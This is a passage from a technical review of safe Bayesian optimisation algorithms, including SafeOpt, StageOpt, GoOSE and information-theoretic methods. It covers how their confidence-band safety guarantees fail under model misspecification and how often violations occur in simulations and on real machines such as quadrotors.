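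The second half of the theorem is that the certified set eventually grows to include all of Rε. While the certified set stays the same, the sets of expanders and maximisers can only shrink, and repeated measurement narrows the widest interval among them. Once all these intervals are at most ε wide, the lower end of each is within ε of f. If some point of Rε is still uncertified, this is accurate enough for an expander to certify a nearby uncertified point, so the certified set grows.

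This can happen at most |R₀| times, since the certified set stays within R₀ when the band is correct. The bound allows for a full series of measurements each time, so its right-hand side is 4(|R₀| + 1) times that of the LSE bound. For the five reachable inputs in the example, the factor is 24.

### Several constraints and no Lipschitz constant

The original SafeOpt uses one function to measure both performance and safety, which is often wrong for robots. Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned the controller of a small quadrotor, for which aggressive settings can track a target well but also amplify sensor noise. A run that constrained only the tracking error ended in a crash. Their algorithm, SafeOpt-MC, gives each constraint, such as a limit on how fast the vehicle may rotate, its own unknown function. It certifies a new setting only if, for every constraint, the Lipschitz rule guarantees that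 the new setting satisfies it, based on some already certified setting. That certified setting can differ between constraints.

The model treats the constraint's index as an extra input to a single function, so one norm bound and one band cover the performance and all the constraints simultaneously. With q constraints, each experiment gives q + 1 readings, so the information gain in β grows faster. The noise need only be sub-Gaussian, a weaker condition than the bounded noise that SafeOpt assumes.

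SafeOpt-MC can also include conditions that the experimenter doesn't choose, such as the battery level. With a suitable kernel, measurements under one condition help to certify settings under another. For the quadrotor, Berkenkamp and colleagues treated the target's speed as a condition and used data from slow flight to find safe settings for faster flight. The method also assumes that at least one certified setting exists for every condition that arises. Otherwise the algorithm has to stop and request input from an expert.

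They found the Lipschitz constant hard to choose, because a high value makes the algorithm too cautious and a low one makes it unsafe. Their practical version leaves it out and certifies x when the lower edge of the current band, μ(x) − βσ(x), is at least h. Seeds always remain certified. If the band contains f, then f(x) ≥ μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h, so the safety proof takes one line and doesn't need the Lipschitz assumption. But there is no longer a proof that the algorithm explores the whole reachable set.

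In the example, this rule certifies only x = 0.5 after the first reading, whereas using L = 1.1 also certified x = 1. Because this rule does not intersect the intervals, a point can lose its certificate when new data lower the band. The algorithm can therefore correct an early mistake, although this helps little if it has already measured at the wrongly certified point.

In 2015, Sui and colleagues had already mentioned the option of relying on the band alone. They also described a combined rule, which certifies a point if either the band or the Lipschitz condition does. For this rule they state a version of the full theorem, with |R₀| + 1 replaced by the total number of inputs in D. LoSBO, a more recent algorithm, instead keeps L and drops the norm bound.

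Without the Lipschitz constant L, the method depends more on the kernel. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore fixed the hyperparameters before the experiments rather than re-estimating them during a run. Maximum likelihood estimates from data the algorithm chose itself can produce a confidence band that does not contain the true function.

### Exploring first, optimising later

SafeOpt measures at whichever expander or maximiser has the widest interval. Comparing widths makes little sense when safety and performance are in different units, such as a temperature and a gripping force. StageOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids this comparison by working in two stages. It first measures only at expanders, always choosing the one with the widest interval, and then runs an ordinary optimiser inside the certified region.

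The two stages can use different kinds of measurement. In a clinical trial, the first stage might record only whether a stimulus is comfortable. The second might record which of two stimuli works better, without giving either a numerical score.

StageOpt still needs a norm bound, a Lipschitz constant for each safety function and safe seeds, and it still assumes that the patient does not change over time. Its theorem uses the narrower band of Chowdhury and Gopalan and so, like SafeOpt-MC, allows sub-Gaussian noise. In simulations with 100 measurements per run, StageOpt ended the first stage when the certified region had not grown for ten measurements, or after 80 at the latest. It expanded the region at least as fast as SafeOpt and reached good values sooner.

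An algorithm published by Schreiter and colleagues in 2015 explores without an optimisation stage. It measures wherever σ is largest among the points the model classifies as safe, and it needs no Lipschitz constant. This suits a user who wants an accurate model of the whole safe region. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that it is wasteful for finding a maximum, because it also measures in parts of the region that matter neither for expanding it nor for performance.

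### Exploring only where the optimiser needs it

StageOpt can also waste measurements if its first stage maps the entire boundary of the certified region when the best point is well inside it. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) presents GoOSE, an algorithm that explores only when an optimiser proposes a point that is not yet certified. Any existing optimiser can make the proposals, including one that does not account for safety.

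GoOSE keeps two sets. The pessimistic set contains the certified points. It follows from the same rule as in SafeOpt, except that GoOSE applies the rule repeatedly within a round until no more points qualify. The optimistic set contains the points it could still certify if the constraint were as high as the upper ends of the intervals permit, less an allowance of ε. The optimiser proposes a point from the optimistic set, and there are then three possibilities:

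- If the point is certified, the optimiser may evaluate it.
- If it is uncertified but still in the optimistic set, GoOSE measures the constraint at safe points that could help to certify it or a point on the way to it.
- If new readings remove it from the optimistic set, the optimiser must propose another.

In the example with the cosine, the optimiser could at first propose x = 7.5 on the island, because the upper ends are still high everywhere. GoOSE would then measure towards the gap until the readings ruled out the island. If the band is correct, it would never enter the gap. If the optimiser settled on x = 0 instead, GoOSE would never need to investigate x = 2.

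GoOSE's theorem bounds the number of constraint measurements much as SafeOpt's does, but GoOSE takes that many only if the proposals require it. On random functions of one and two inputs, GoOSE approached the best safe value faster than SafeOpt and StageOpt. The advantage was larger with two inputs, where the boundary has more points that are irrelevant to the maximum.

GoOSE removes L as a separate assumption by measuring distance with the kernel itself,

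d(x, x′) = √( k(x, x) − 2k(x, x′) + k(x′, x′) ).

With this distance, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality makes B a valid Lipschitz constant for every function with norm at most B, though it can be a cautious choice. With B = 2 in the example, a lower end of 1.29 at x = 0 certifies x = 0.5 but not x = 1. In their experiments, Turchetta and colleagues certified points by the band alone, without this constant, and used β = 3 instead of the theoretical value.

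GoOSE also applies to problems where one decision limits the next, such as steering a rover. A patch of ground may be safe to stand on but have no safe way out. GoOSE excludes such places under two further assumptions, that the user knows where each move leads and that safe paths connect the seeds. In simulations on Mars terrain data, it found a first safe path to its goal with 30% of the measurements needed by an earlier algorithm that explored without regard to the goal.

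### Measuring what is most informative about safety

All these algorithms choose where to measure by the width of an interval, but a reading at a point with a wide interval may not settle whether some other point is safe. The algorithm in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) directly scores each candidate measurement by how much it would reveal about the safety of other points. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) adds an optimiser and proves that the method converges.

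Let p be the model's probability that a point z is safe. The entropy −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) measures the uncertainty about whether z is safe. It is largest at p = 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. For each point x certified as safe, the algorithm calculates how much a measurement at x would lower the entropy at z, on average over the possible results. The score of x is the largest such reduction over all z. The average of the exact entropy has no simple formula, so Bottero and colleagues replace the entropy with a close approximation whose average does have one.

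After the first reading in the cosine example, the model gives x = 1 an 87% probability of being safe, which is an entropy of 0.39. A reading at x = 0.5 would lower the entropy to 0.16 on average, while another at x = 0 would barely change it. If exploration is the only aim, the algorithm therefore measures at x = 0.5. If it is also searching for the maximum, it gives each point a second score for how much a reading there would reveal about the best safe value, and measures at the point with the highest score of either kind. Comparing the two scores works best when performance and safety are on similar scales.

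This method uses the lower edge of the band to certify points and needs no Lipschitz constant. But it never withdraws a certificate, so an early mistake is again permanent. The reachable set also needs a new definition, since the old one used L. Bottero and colleagues consider all data sets that would reduce βσ to ε or less on the current safe set and keep the true constraint inside the band. A new point is reachable if the model would certify it no matter which of these data sets it received. They prove that the algorithm eventually certifies every point that is reachable in this sense.

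On functions drawn from a Gaussian process with constant noise, the method performed about as well as SafeOpt. Its advantage was clearer in tests with four and six inputs where one half of the domain was noisier than the other. The method's score accounts for the noise at each point, whereas SafeOpt uses only the width of the interval and took about as many measurements in the noisier half as in the other.

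The method can search a continuous domain without a grid, but it must then search over x and z together, which doubles the number of dimensions. The convergence proof covers only finite domains. The safety guarantee still needs the norm bound B.

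## What fails, and what survives, when the true function lies outside the model?

The safety proofs for SafeOpt and its successors take only a few lines once the band μ(x) ± βσ(x) contains f. A wrong model therefore causes an earlier step to fail, either the derivation of the band or the choice of the Lipschitz constant L, depending on what is wrong with the model.

### Where each proof breaks

Suppose f has RKHS norm 4, but the user has set B = 2. For noise-free data, the frequentist derivation uses |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ ‖f‖σ(x) and then replaces ‖f‖ with B. This replacement fails. Because σ(x) is the largest possible error at x for a function of norm 1, some function of norm 4 has an error of 4σ(x).

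With noisy data, the noise term in the multiplier can compensate for a B that is too small. In the earlier example with four readings at x = 0, Abbasi-Yadkori's multiplier was about 5, with 2 for the function and 3 for the noise. An error of 4σ(x) still fits inside this band if the noise is mild. The formula L = B/ℓ has no noise term, so an L derived from too small a B has no such margin.

The first step of the Bayesian proof fails if the kernel or length scale is wrong. That step applies the bound exp(−β²/2) to a normal variable with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), but under the true prior, f(x) has a different mean and standard deviation. The frequentist proof uses the reproducing property, which requires f to lie in the RKHS. A bump of width 0.5, for example, lies outside the RKHS of a squared exponential kernel with length scale 1.

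A jump in f is worse, because SafeOpt's proof can no longer use either the confidence band or the Lipschitz condition. Every function in the RKHS of a continuous kernel is continuous, so f lies outside it, and no finite Lipschitz constant L holds across a jump. The grid argument that extends the Bayesian band to a continuous domain also fails, because it needs a limit on the slope of f.

Wrong assumptions about the noise break the self-normalised inequality but leave the part of the proof about f intact. If the true noise constant is 2R rather than R, the noise part of the multiplier is half as large as it should be. If extreme errors are too frequent for any sub-Gaussian constant, the inequality doesn't apply. A drifting sensor violates the separate condition that each error has mean zero given everything that happened before, and repeated measurements can then settle on the wrong value.

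### A length scale that is twice too long

To quantify the effect of a wrong length scale, suppose that f is drawn from a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel, s² = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, but the model uses ℓ = 1. We measure f(0) without noise and use it to predict f(0.5).

In the model, the correlation between the two values is exp(−0.125) = 0.882. The prediction is therefore 0.882 f(0), with a stated variance of 1 − 0.882² = 0.22 and a stated standard deviation of 0.47. The true correlation is only exp(−0.5) = 0.607. The actual error is f(0.5) − 0.882 f(0), and its variance is

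1 − 2 × 0.882 × 0.607 + 0.882² = 0.71,

which gives a standard deviation of 0.84. A band of two stated standard deviations has a half-width of 0.94, or 1.12 actual standard deviations. It contains f(0.5) in about 74% of draws instead of 95%.

Most of this loss comes from the band's width, not its centre. Even the best possible prediction, 0.607 f(0), has an error with standard deviation 0.80, so a band of half-width 0.94 around it would have only 76% coverage.

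Now let the threshold be 0 and the measurement f(0) = 1.2. The lower edge of the band at x = 0.5 is 1.06 − 0.94 = 0.12, so a safe algorithm using the band with β = 2 certifies the point as safe. The probability that f(0.5) is below zero is 1.2% under the model but 18% under the true prior.

More measurements make the coverage worse. The table shows the prediction at x = 0.5 as noise-free measurements accumulate around it.

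| Measurements at | Stated standard deviation | Actual standard deviation | Coverage of the two-σ band | β needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 74% | 3.5 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 44% | 6.7 |
| −1, 0, 1 and 2 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 26% | 11.8 |

The true function varies so fast that the two outer measurements barely help predict f(0.5). They are informative under the model, however, so the model's standard deviation still falls. A β increased to cover the error after one measurement is therefore far too small after four.

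Assuming a length scale that is too short is much less dangerous than assuming one that is too long. If the true length scale is 1 and the model uses 0.5, the two-σ band after one measurement contains f(0.5) in 99.6% of draws. However, the algorithm needs more measurements to certify the same region.

### Functions that almost fit

Real functions probably never satisfy the assumptions exactly, so a useful theory must cover functions that come close. Bogunovic and Krause assume that some function g with RKHS norm at most B satisfies |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε at every input. Here ε bounds the gap between the true function and the model, whereas in LSE and SafeOpt ε is an accuracy the user chooses. The function f may have a norm much larger than B or lie outside the RKHS.

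Write m(x) for the difference f(x) − g(x). Each reading is then g(xᵢ) + m(xᵢ) plus noise. Without the term m, the ordinary band would contain g. Because the posterior mean is a weighted sum of the readings, this term shifts it by w₁m(x₁) + … + wₜm(xₜ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the shift is at most

√(Σwᵢ²) · √(Σm(xᵢ)²) ≤ (σ(x)/√λ) · ε√t.

The last step uses Σwᵢ² ≤ σ²(x)/λ, which came up in the derivation of the frequentist band. At x itself, f can differ from g by another ε. So with probability at least 1 − δ, for all x and t,

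|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ (β + ε√t/√λ) σ(x) + ε.

Bogunovic and Krause developed the wider band for optimisation, but it also gives a corrected rule for safe exploration. After t readings, certify x only if

μ(x) − (β + ε√t/√λ) σ(x) − ε ≥ h.

If the assumption about g holds, every certified point then has f(x) ≥ h. A Lipschitz rule needs the same correction. Because L applies to g, the lower limit for f(x′) is the lower edge of the band for g at x, minus L·d(x, x′), minus ε.

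The factor √t looks alarming, but at a point that the algorithm measures repeatedly it does no harm. If all t readings are at x and s² = 1, then σ²(x) = λ/(t + λ), and the extra term is

(ε√t/√λ) · √(λ/(t + λ)) = ε√(t/(t + λ)) < ε.

Including the additional ε for the difference between f and g, the total allowance for bias stays below 2ε however long the algorithm runs. Even this bound is conservative, since the average of many readings at x approaches f(x) itself. The allowance remains because the proof first compares the estimate with g and then compares g with f.

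In the earlier example, four readings at x = 0 were enough to certify that point, given an average reading of 2, a threshold of 0.5, B = 2 and R = 0.5. A gap of ε = 0.1 raises the number to five.

Far from the data, the bound is much looser. After 100 readings at x = 0, the extra term at x = 1 is 1.59 for the same ε of 0.1, more than enough to prevent certification. The actual shift there can't exceed ε(|w₁| + … + |wₜ|), which is 0.06. The weights depend only on where the measurements were, so a program can compute this sum and use it instead of the √t term. Bogunovic and Krause's form is convenient for proofs because it contains σ(x). For example, they show that if the algorithm always measures where σ is largest, the extra term is at most ε√((2 + 1/λ)γ) at every input, without the √t factor.

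The user still has to supply both B and ε, and the two depend on each other. Take the bump of width 0.5 from above, with height 1, and a kernel with length scale 1. One way to construct g is to remove the bump's high frequencies, and the integral over frequencies gives these values:

| Gap ε | Norm of g |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 8.1 |
| 0.001 | 57 |

A rough fit needs only a small norm here. With B = 1.5 and ε = 0.1, the corrected rule is valid for a function that no norm bound alone could cover. But finding these numbers required knowing the function, and whether we can estimate ε from the measurements is a separate problem.

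### Low regret does not imply safety

The usual way to judge an optimiser is its regret, the sum of max f − f(xₜ) over all T measurements. When ε is known, Bogunovic and Krause's algorithm EC-GP-UCB measures wherever the upper edge of the widened band is highest. Its regret is at most of the order of

B√(γT) + √((log(1/δ) + γ)γT) + εT√γ.

The first two terms are the same as without misspecification. If γ grows slowly, they become negligible per measurement as T increases. The last term allows an average shortfall of order ε√γ that does not vanish as T increases.

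Their other algorithm achieves the same bound, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing ε. It works in episodes, each twice as long as the one before. During an episode it measures where σ is largest among the remaining candidates, and afterwards it discards every candidate whose upper edge is below the highest lower edge. It uses the ordinary β, so the band may not contain the true function and the algorithm may discard the maximum. Bogunovic and Krause prove that it always keeps a point whose value is within 2ε√((2 + 1/λ)γ) of the best candidate it had before discarding.

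Measuring in this way is important for the proof because an optimiser that follows the upper edge of the ordinary band may rarely measure near the maximum. σ can then stay large there, and nothing limits the effect of the unknown gap.

Some dependence on εT is unavoidable. Let f be zero everywhere except at one point of a continuous domain, where it equals ε. This f satisfies the assumption, because a smooth function of bounded norm can stay within ε of it. Any algorithm will almost surely evaluate f only where it is zero, so its regret is εT.

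None of this makes a run safe, because regret adds up the shortfalls from the maximum and ignores the safety threshold. If 50 of 10,000 measurements are unsafe and each is 2 below the maximum, they add 0.01 to the average regret. An invalid band also does limited harm to an optimiser, since wrongly discarding a good point adds at most a bounded amount of regret per measurement. A safe explorer using the same band may certify a point that injures the patient.

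The corrected rule must subtract ε because the spike could also point downward. Suppose that g is less than ε above the threshold at some untested point, and that f is lower than g by ε there and equal to g everywhere else. The point is then unsafe, and no measurement elsewhere can reveal this. The certification rule needs an upper bound on ε in advance, although optimisers can adapt to an unknown ε.

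In *Approximation Theory Based Methods for RKHS Bandits*, Takemori and Sato (2020) know ε because they create the gap on purpose. To save computing time, they replace the RKHS with combinations of a limited number of functions, chosen to keep the error below a level they set according to T. They then apply an algorithm for misspecified linear models. An experimenter can't control the gap between a patient's response and a kernel in this way.

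### What more measurements can achieve

The results so far apply at any finite time, but some asymptotic theorems hold even when the kernel is wrong. Teckentrup (2019), in *Convergence of Gaussian Process Regression with Estimated Hyper-parameters*, proves one for a fixed function, noise-free measurements and Matérn kernels. The function need not be in the RKHS of the kernel, and the user may estimate the hyperparameters by any method, provided they stay between fixed positive limits. If the measurements fill the domain evenly, the posterior mean still converges to f. A wrong length scale changes the constant in the error bound but not the rate of convergence.

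*Convergence Guarantees for Gaussian Process Means With Misspecified Likelihoods and Smoothness* (Wynne, Briol and Girolami, 2020) bounds the error when measurements are noisy. For a function of two inputs with two square-integrable derivatives, evenly spread measurements and normal noise, the best Matérn kernel according to its theorem has ν = 2. The bound on the root-mean-square error then falls like n^(−1/3) for n measurements, so halving it takes eight times as much data. With ν = 5, the kernel is much too smooth and the bound falls like n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as much data.

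They also allow arbitrary errors in the readings. If a fixed number of readings contain bounded errors and the rest are exact, the root-mean-square error over the domain still goes to zero, but their bound on the largest error doesn't shrink. Convergence on average is enough for a map of chlorophyll, but not for a clinician who needs to know the value at the next setting. If the noise has infinite variance, the bounds can be infinite.

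A converging mean doesn't make the band valid either. Teckentrup points out that shrinking the signal variance can push the stated variance to zero without changing the error. A kernel that is too smooth has a similar effect. Takemori and Sato quote a classical bound on the noise-free σ for the squared exponential kernel. If r is the greatest distance from any input to its nearest measurement, the largest σ is at most C₁ exp(−C₂/r) for some constants C₁ and C₂ once r is small. For functions with only a few derivatives, no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than a fixed power of r. So σ eventually becomes tiny compared with the possible error, as in the length-scale example, where coverage fell from 74% to 26%. Neither Teckentrup nor Wynne and colleagues prove that the mean converges when the kernel is squared exponential.

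Evenly spread measurements are a demanding condition for the algorithms discussed here, because level-set methods concentrate their measurements near the boundary. For optimisers, Wynne and colleagues suggest measuring only at points where σ is at least a fixed fraction of its largest value. For sufficiently smooth Matérn kernels this keeps the measurements evenly spread, and they prove that the optimiser finds the maximum of a noise-free function even if the function lies outside the RKHS. A level-set method could adopt the same restriction, but a safe explorer couldn't, because it would have to measure in regions about which it knows almost nothing.

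*Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes* (Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer, 2018) proves a more general result about exploration. Its algorithm, RMILE, works on a finite grid and scores each candidate by the expected increase in the number of points classified as above the threshold after a measurement there. If the prior puts every point above the threshold, this rule could stall, because it might keep measuring where the function is highest to preserve the large set. RMILE therefore never lets a candidate's score fall below a small positive multiple of σ.

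The proof needs only two properties of the score:

- When σ at a candidate is small, an upper limit that depends only on σ holds for its score, and this limit goes to zero as σ does.
- The score is never below some strictly increasing function of σ, which also goes to zero.

If RMILE runs forever, it measures every grid point infinitely often, whatever the prior. If it measured some point only finitely often, σ and the score there would each stay above some positive value, while the scores of points measured infinitely often would approach zero. RMILE would then have to measure the first point again, which is a contradiction. If the noise is independent with mean zero and finite variance, the estimate at every grid point therefore converges to the true value.

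Other level-set rules lack this property. LSE labels points permanently, so it never corrects an early mistake. Straddle subtracts |μ(x) − h| from its score, which can keep the score low at a point where μ(x) is far on the wrong side of h.

In one test, Zanette and colleagues gave RMILE a noise standard deviation of 3 when the true one was 30. RMILE clearly outperformed the version without the minimum score, and by a wider margin than when the noise was small and correctly specified. But the minimum score in this test was only 10⁻⁸ times σ. In principle, such a small minimum may take effect only after an enormous number of measurements, and the theorem sets no limit on that number.

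The theorem also doesn't help with safe exploration, because an algorithm that returns to every grid point returns to the unsafe ones too. Zanette and colleagues used RMILE to find how precise an aircraft's sensors must be for a collision-avoidance system, and each reading used 500 simulated encounters. If someone notices a wrong label in such a study before building the system, some extra simulation can correct it. But when a measurement can cause a seizure, later readings can't undo that harm, even if they correct the model.

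One can try to express this difference by weighting the two kinds of error. Zanette and colleagues show that if wrongly including a point is 39 times as bad as wrongly leaving it out, labelling a point "above" only when its posterior probability exceeds 97.5% minimises the expected loss. This again assumes that the posterior is right. In the length-scale example, the model gives f(0.5) a 98.8% probability of being safe, so the rule includes the point. The true probability is 82%, so at that weighting the point should be left out.

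### Jumps

The convergence theorems cover many rough functions but not discontinuous ones. Suppose f is 1 up to x = 1.2 and −1 beyond, with h = 0, β = 2 and the kernel and noise variance of the SafeOpt example. Readings of 1 at x = 0, 0.5 and 1 give a band from 0.20 to 1.50 at x = 1.5. An algorithm that relies on the band certifies this point as safe, and so does the Lipschitz rule with L = 1.1. The point also has the widest interval of the certified points on a grid with spacing 0.5, so the algorithm measures there next. The reading is about −1, more than five standard deviations below the prediction.

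The theory of bounded misspecification applies to this function but doesn't help the algorithm. A continuous g can't match a jump of height 2, so it differs from f by at least 1 close to the jump, and ε must be at least 1. Because the theory uses a single ε for the whole domain, the corrected rule subtracts at least 1 at every input, even far from the jump, where the error is small. Since f never exceeds 1, the algorithm can certify practically nothing.

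Level-set estimation has a different problem. In this example, no input makes f equal the threshold, although a clear boundary separates safe inputs from unsafe ones. Betti and colleagues note that a method that searches for solutions of f(x) = h may therefore be looking for an empty set. They tested this on a simulated ball that rolls between two walls and comes to rest in one of two hollows. The inputs were the bounciness of the walls, the launch speed and the friction, and the output was the ball's final position. Straddle did well with few runs but never reached an F1 score of 0.97 within 250, while support vector machines trained only on the labels did.

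The difference was larger for a model of a genetic switch with four inputs, in which one of two proteins ends up dominant. In 250 runs, the Gaussian-process methods didn't reach an F1 score of 0.95 from any starting design, while Betti and colleagues' own classifier reached 0.99 from some of them. The Gaussian processes fell short even though cross-validation reset the length scales and ν of their Matérn kernels after every batch.

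Another option is to divide the domain and fit a separate Gaussian process on each side of a jump, but Betti and colleagues caution that this requires more resources as the jumps become more numerous and complex. Their classifier assumes noise-free outputs and refines only the parts of the boundary that the initial runs revealed, so it may miss a separate region. It also needs examples from both sides of the boundary, but a safe explorer isn't allowed to collect the unsafe ones.

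## How often are the safety guarantees broken in experiments and in use?

In a simulation the experimenter knows the true function, so they can repeat an experiment thousands of times and count the failures. Fiedler and colleagues did this for the constant multiplier β = 2, which many programs use instead of a formula from the theory. They kept the kernel, the length scale and the noise variance correct, so the failures came only from the width of the band.

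### The same band can fail almost always or almost never

The experiment used 100 random functions on the interval from 0 to 1, each with an RKHS norm of 10 for a squared exponential kernel with length scale 0.14. For each function, it used 10,000 data sets, each with 100 readings at random inputs and normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A data set counted as a failure if the function left the band μ(x) ± 2σ(x) at any point on a fine grid.

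Across the 100 functions, the band failed on an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882. If all the functions had been equally difficult, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 45. The largest possible standard deviation with this average is 4,453, which would require the band to fail on either all or none of each function's data sets. The observed standard deviation is close enough to that maximum to imply that at least 70 of the functions had fewer than 2,000 failures or more than 8,000, and that at least one had more than 8,000.

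The average coverage of 73% therefore describes most individual functions poorly. A clinician with one patient is dealing with one response function, and the band for that function may be almost always right or almost always wrong when the experiment is repeated with fresh noise.

A multiplier of 2 is too small here because, even without noise, the error for a function of norm 10 can be as large as 10σ(x). Abbasi-Yadkori's formula, with δ = 0.01 and R equal to the standard deviation of the noise, gives a multiplier of at least 13.

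### From a broken band to an unsafe measurement

A broken band leads to harm only if its lower edge is too high at a point that makes the algorithm certify something unsafe. Fiedler and colleagues therefore also ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions of norm 10. They set the threshold 0.2 standard deviations below each function's mean value, so that a sizeable part of the domain was unsafe. The Lipschitz constant was 10% larger than the steepest slope they found on a fine grid.

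The experiments compared β = 2 with Abbasi-Yadkori's formula for three values of the norm bound B, allowing a failure probability of 1%. The last column of the table shows the quality of the final answer on a scale where the threshold is 0% and the function's maximum is 100%.

| Band | Runs with an unsafe measurement, average | The same, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final answer |
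|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.9% | 89% |
| B = 2.5 (too small) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.2% | 89% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.4% | 82% |
| B = 20 (too large) | 0 | 0 | 68.3% | 77% |

On the worst function, SafeOpt with β = 2 took at least one unsafe measurement in 2,862 of 10,000 runs (28.62%). It did so in 1,338 runs with the norm understated as 2.5, and in none with the correct norm. Across all 100 functions, the average rate with β = 2 was 3.95%. Given that average and the 28.62% maximum, at least 11 functions must have exceeded the permitted 1%.

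In the row for B = 2.5, one of the random functions had violations more than thirteen times as often as the 99% guarantee allows. Pooling the results across functions hides this. The guarantee then appears to hold, because violations occurred in only 0.86% of all runs.

With the correct norm, SafeOpt had no safety violations in a million runs, far better than the promised 99%. This is partly because in almost a third of these runs it never explored beyond its starting point, where it could not violate the safety constraint.

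### What one synthetic function can show

Fiedler and colleagues chose the function with 2,862 violations because it was the worst of the 100. They defend this choice by arguing that a safety guarantee has to hold for every function it covers. A guarantee of 99% safety for all functions of norm 10 is therefore false if even one of them has violations in 29% of runs. The 29% figure comes from 10,000 runs and is accurate to within about one percentage point.

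The same function is weak evidence of how often a real machine will go wrong. It was built from randomly weighted basis functions, a method that, according to the paper, tends to produce bumpier functions than the main alternative, and bumpy functions are harder for the band to contain. The performance of a well-designed controller may vary much more smoothly with its settings. The validity of the band with B = 10 rests on the theorem, which covers functions that nobody simulated, and a single well-behaved function could not have established it.

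Other simulations used a wrong kernel. When the length scale of a Matérn kernel was four times too long, Fiedler and colleagues report violations in 12.57% of all runs, even with a multiplier from the theory, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. The overall rate can't exceed the rate for the worst function, so at least one of these figures must be wrong, but both are far above 1%. Using a squared exponential kernel for functions generated with a Matérn 3/2 kernel made almost no difference to performance as long as the length scale was right. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that the length scale matters more than the type of kernel in this setting.

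### Constant multipliers and fixed hyperparameters

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) write in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that, to the best of their knowledge, all earlier implementations of SafeOpt-type algorithms replaced the theoretical multiplier with a heuristic, usually a constant. Berkenkamp and co-workers used 2 on quadrotors, Baumann and co-workers used 3 on a rotating pendulum, and Sukhija and co-workers used 4 in an algorithm for dynamical systems.

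Berkenkamp and colleagues explain that a constant multiplier β roughly limits the probability of failure in each experiment, not over the whole run. Under the model, if β = 2 and the lower edge of a setting's confidence interval lies exactly on the threshold, the setting has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. If a run had 30 such settings, all independent, the chance of at least one violation would be 50%. The true figure is usually lower, because many of the settings an algorithm tries are well above the threshold.

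Practitioners also choose the hyperparameters by judgement and keep them fixed during the run. Stenger and colleagues report that the most common choice is a Matérn 3/2 kernel with short length scales. Berkenkamp and colleagues let two gains in one of the quadrotor's controllers vary between −0.6 and 0.1, and set both length scales to 0.05. In effect, they assumed that changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 could alter the performance completely.

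Fixed hyperparameters can still be wrong. Stenger and colleagues point out that it isn't always clear how to determine them for a truly unknown function. In *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022) call reliable hyperparameters crucial for avoiding safety violations and propose learning them from data.

The review by Stenger and colleagues cites one case in which misspecified hyperparameters led to actual safety violations, reported in 2019 by Wischnewski and co-workers, who were tuning an autonomous race car. The review doesn't give the number of violations or their consequences. It lists the study among those with β = 2, short length scales and fixed hyperparameters, so the usual precautions may not be enough.

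### What happened on real machines

In some of the best-documented experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues used a small commercial quadrotor tracked by overhead cameras. Each experiment lasted five seconds and required the drone to move one metre sideways. In the first test, the only constraint was that a setting should not perform much worse than the initial one. The permitted range included gains that would certainly have caused a crash, and the initial setting was close to unstable ones. In 30 experiments, the algorithm tried no setting below the performance threshold and found one that gave a smooth, fast response.

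In the crash mentioned earlier, which happened with a second controller, the constraint on the tracking error did not capture the danger, so the crash is not evidence that the confidence band was wrong. After the experimenters also limited the drone's rotation to 0.5 radians per second, the algorithm stopped short of the dangerous settings. The drone then learned to fly a circle with a radius of one metre, at first at 1 metre per second and later at up to 1.8, without a reported violation of either constraint. The length scales were shorter than necessary for this drone, which made the search overly cautious.

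Stenger and colleagues list further uses of safe exploration on rotating drives, a pendulum and legged robots, as well as car steering controllers tuned with LoSBO, the algorithm that drops the norm bound. Kirschner and colleagues applied a safe method to the Swiss free-electron laser, a particle accelerator, in 2019. Sarikhani and colleagues used one in 2021 to program deep brain stimulation against tremor. Fiedler and colleagues cite both the laser and the brain stimulation work but give no count of violations for either.

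Much of this evidence comes from machines that a laboratory can repair. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 hardware studies of Bayesian optimisation. Of these, 26 used laboratory demonstrators such as pendulums and quadrotors, and 57 used the basic method without safe exploration or any other extension. The spinal cord stimulation study by Sui and colleagues had one patient.

### The case for heuristic bands

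Despite the simulation results, practitioners can reasonably defend constant multipliers. Algorithms that use them have tuned many machines successfully, and a valid confidence band can prevent an algorithm from doing anything.

A valid band requires a much larger margin than a band with β = 2. Suppose that B = 10, δ = 0.01, the signal variance is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. After one reading at the seed, σ is about 0.1 and the valid multiplier is 13.7, so the lower edge of the band is 1.4 below the estimate. SafeOpt can then certify a neighbouring point only if the estimate at the seed is more than 1.4 above the threshold. After 20 readings, the margin is still 0.32. With β = 2, the margin is 0.2 after the first reading and 0.04 after the twentieth.

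This calculation also assumes that the user knows the norm, but in practice the user has to guess it. A more cautious guess means a larger bound, and when Fiedler and colleagues doubled the bound from 10 to 20, the share of runs that never started rose from 30% to 68%. They add that it is hard to say what a cautious guess would be, because there is no established method for turning an engineer's knowledge of a machine into a bound on the norm.

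Deliberately short length scales widen the band, which may also make up for a small multiplier such as β = 2. No theorem quantifies this extra protection, though, and it disappears if the length scale that engineers thought was short is in fact too long.

Fiedler and colleagues accept that constant values of the multiplier β can be useful, but conclude that SafeOpt-type algorithms, as used in practice, behave cautiously without enforcing hard safety constraints. Cautious behaviour may be enough if a crash only means repeating the experiment, since the user can then adjust β by trial and error. But β has to be right before the first measurement if a violation could injure someone.

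### How much do clean runs prove?

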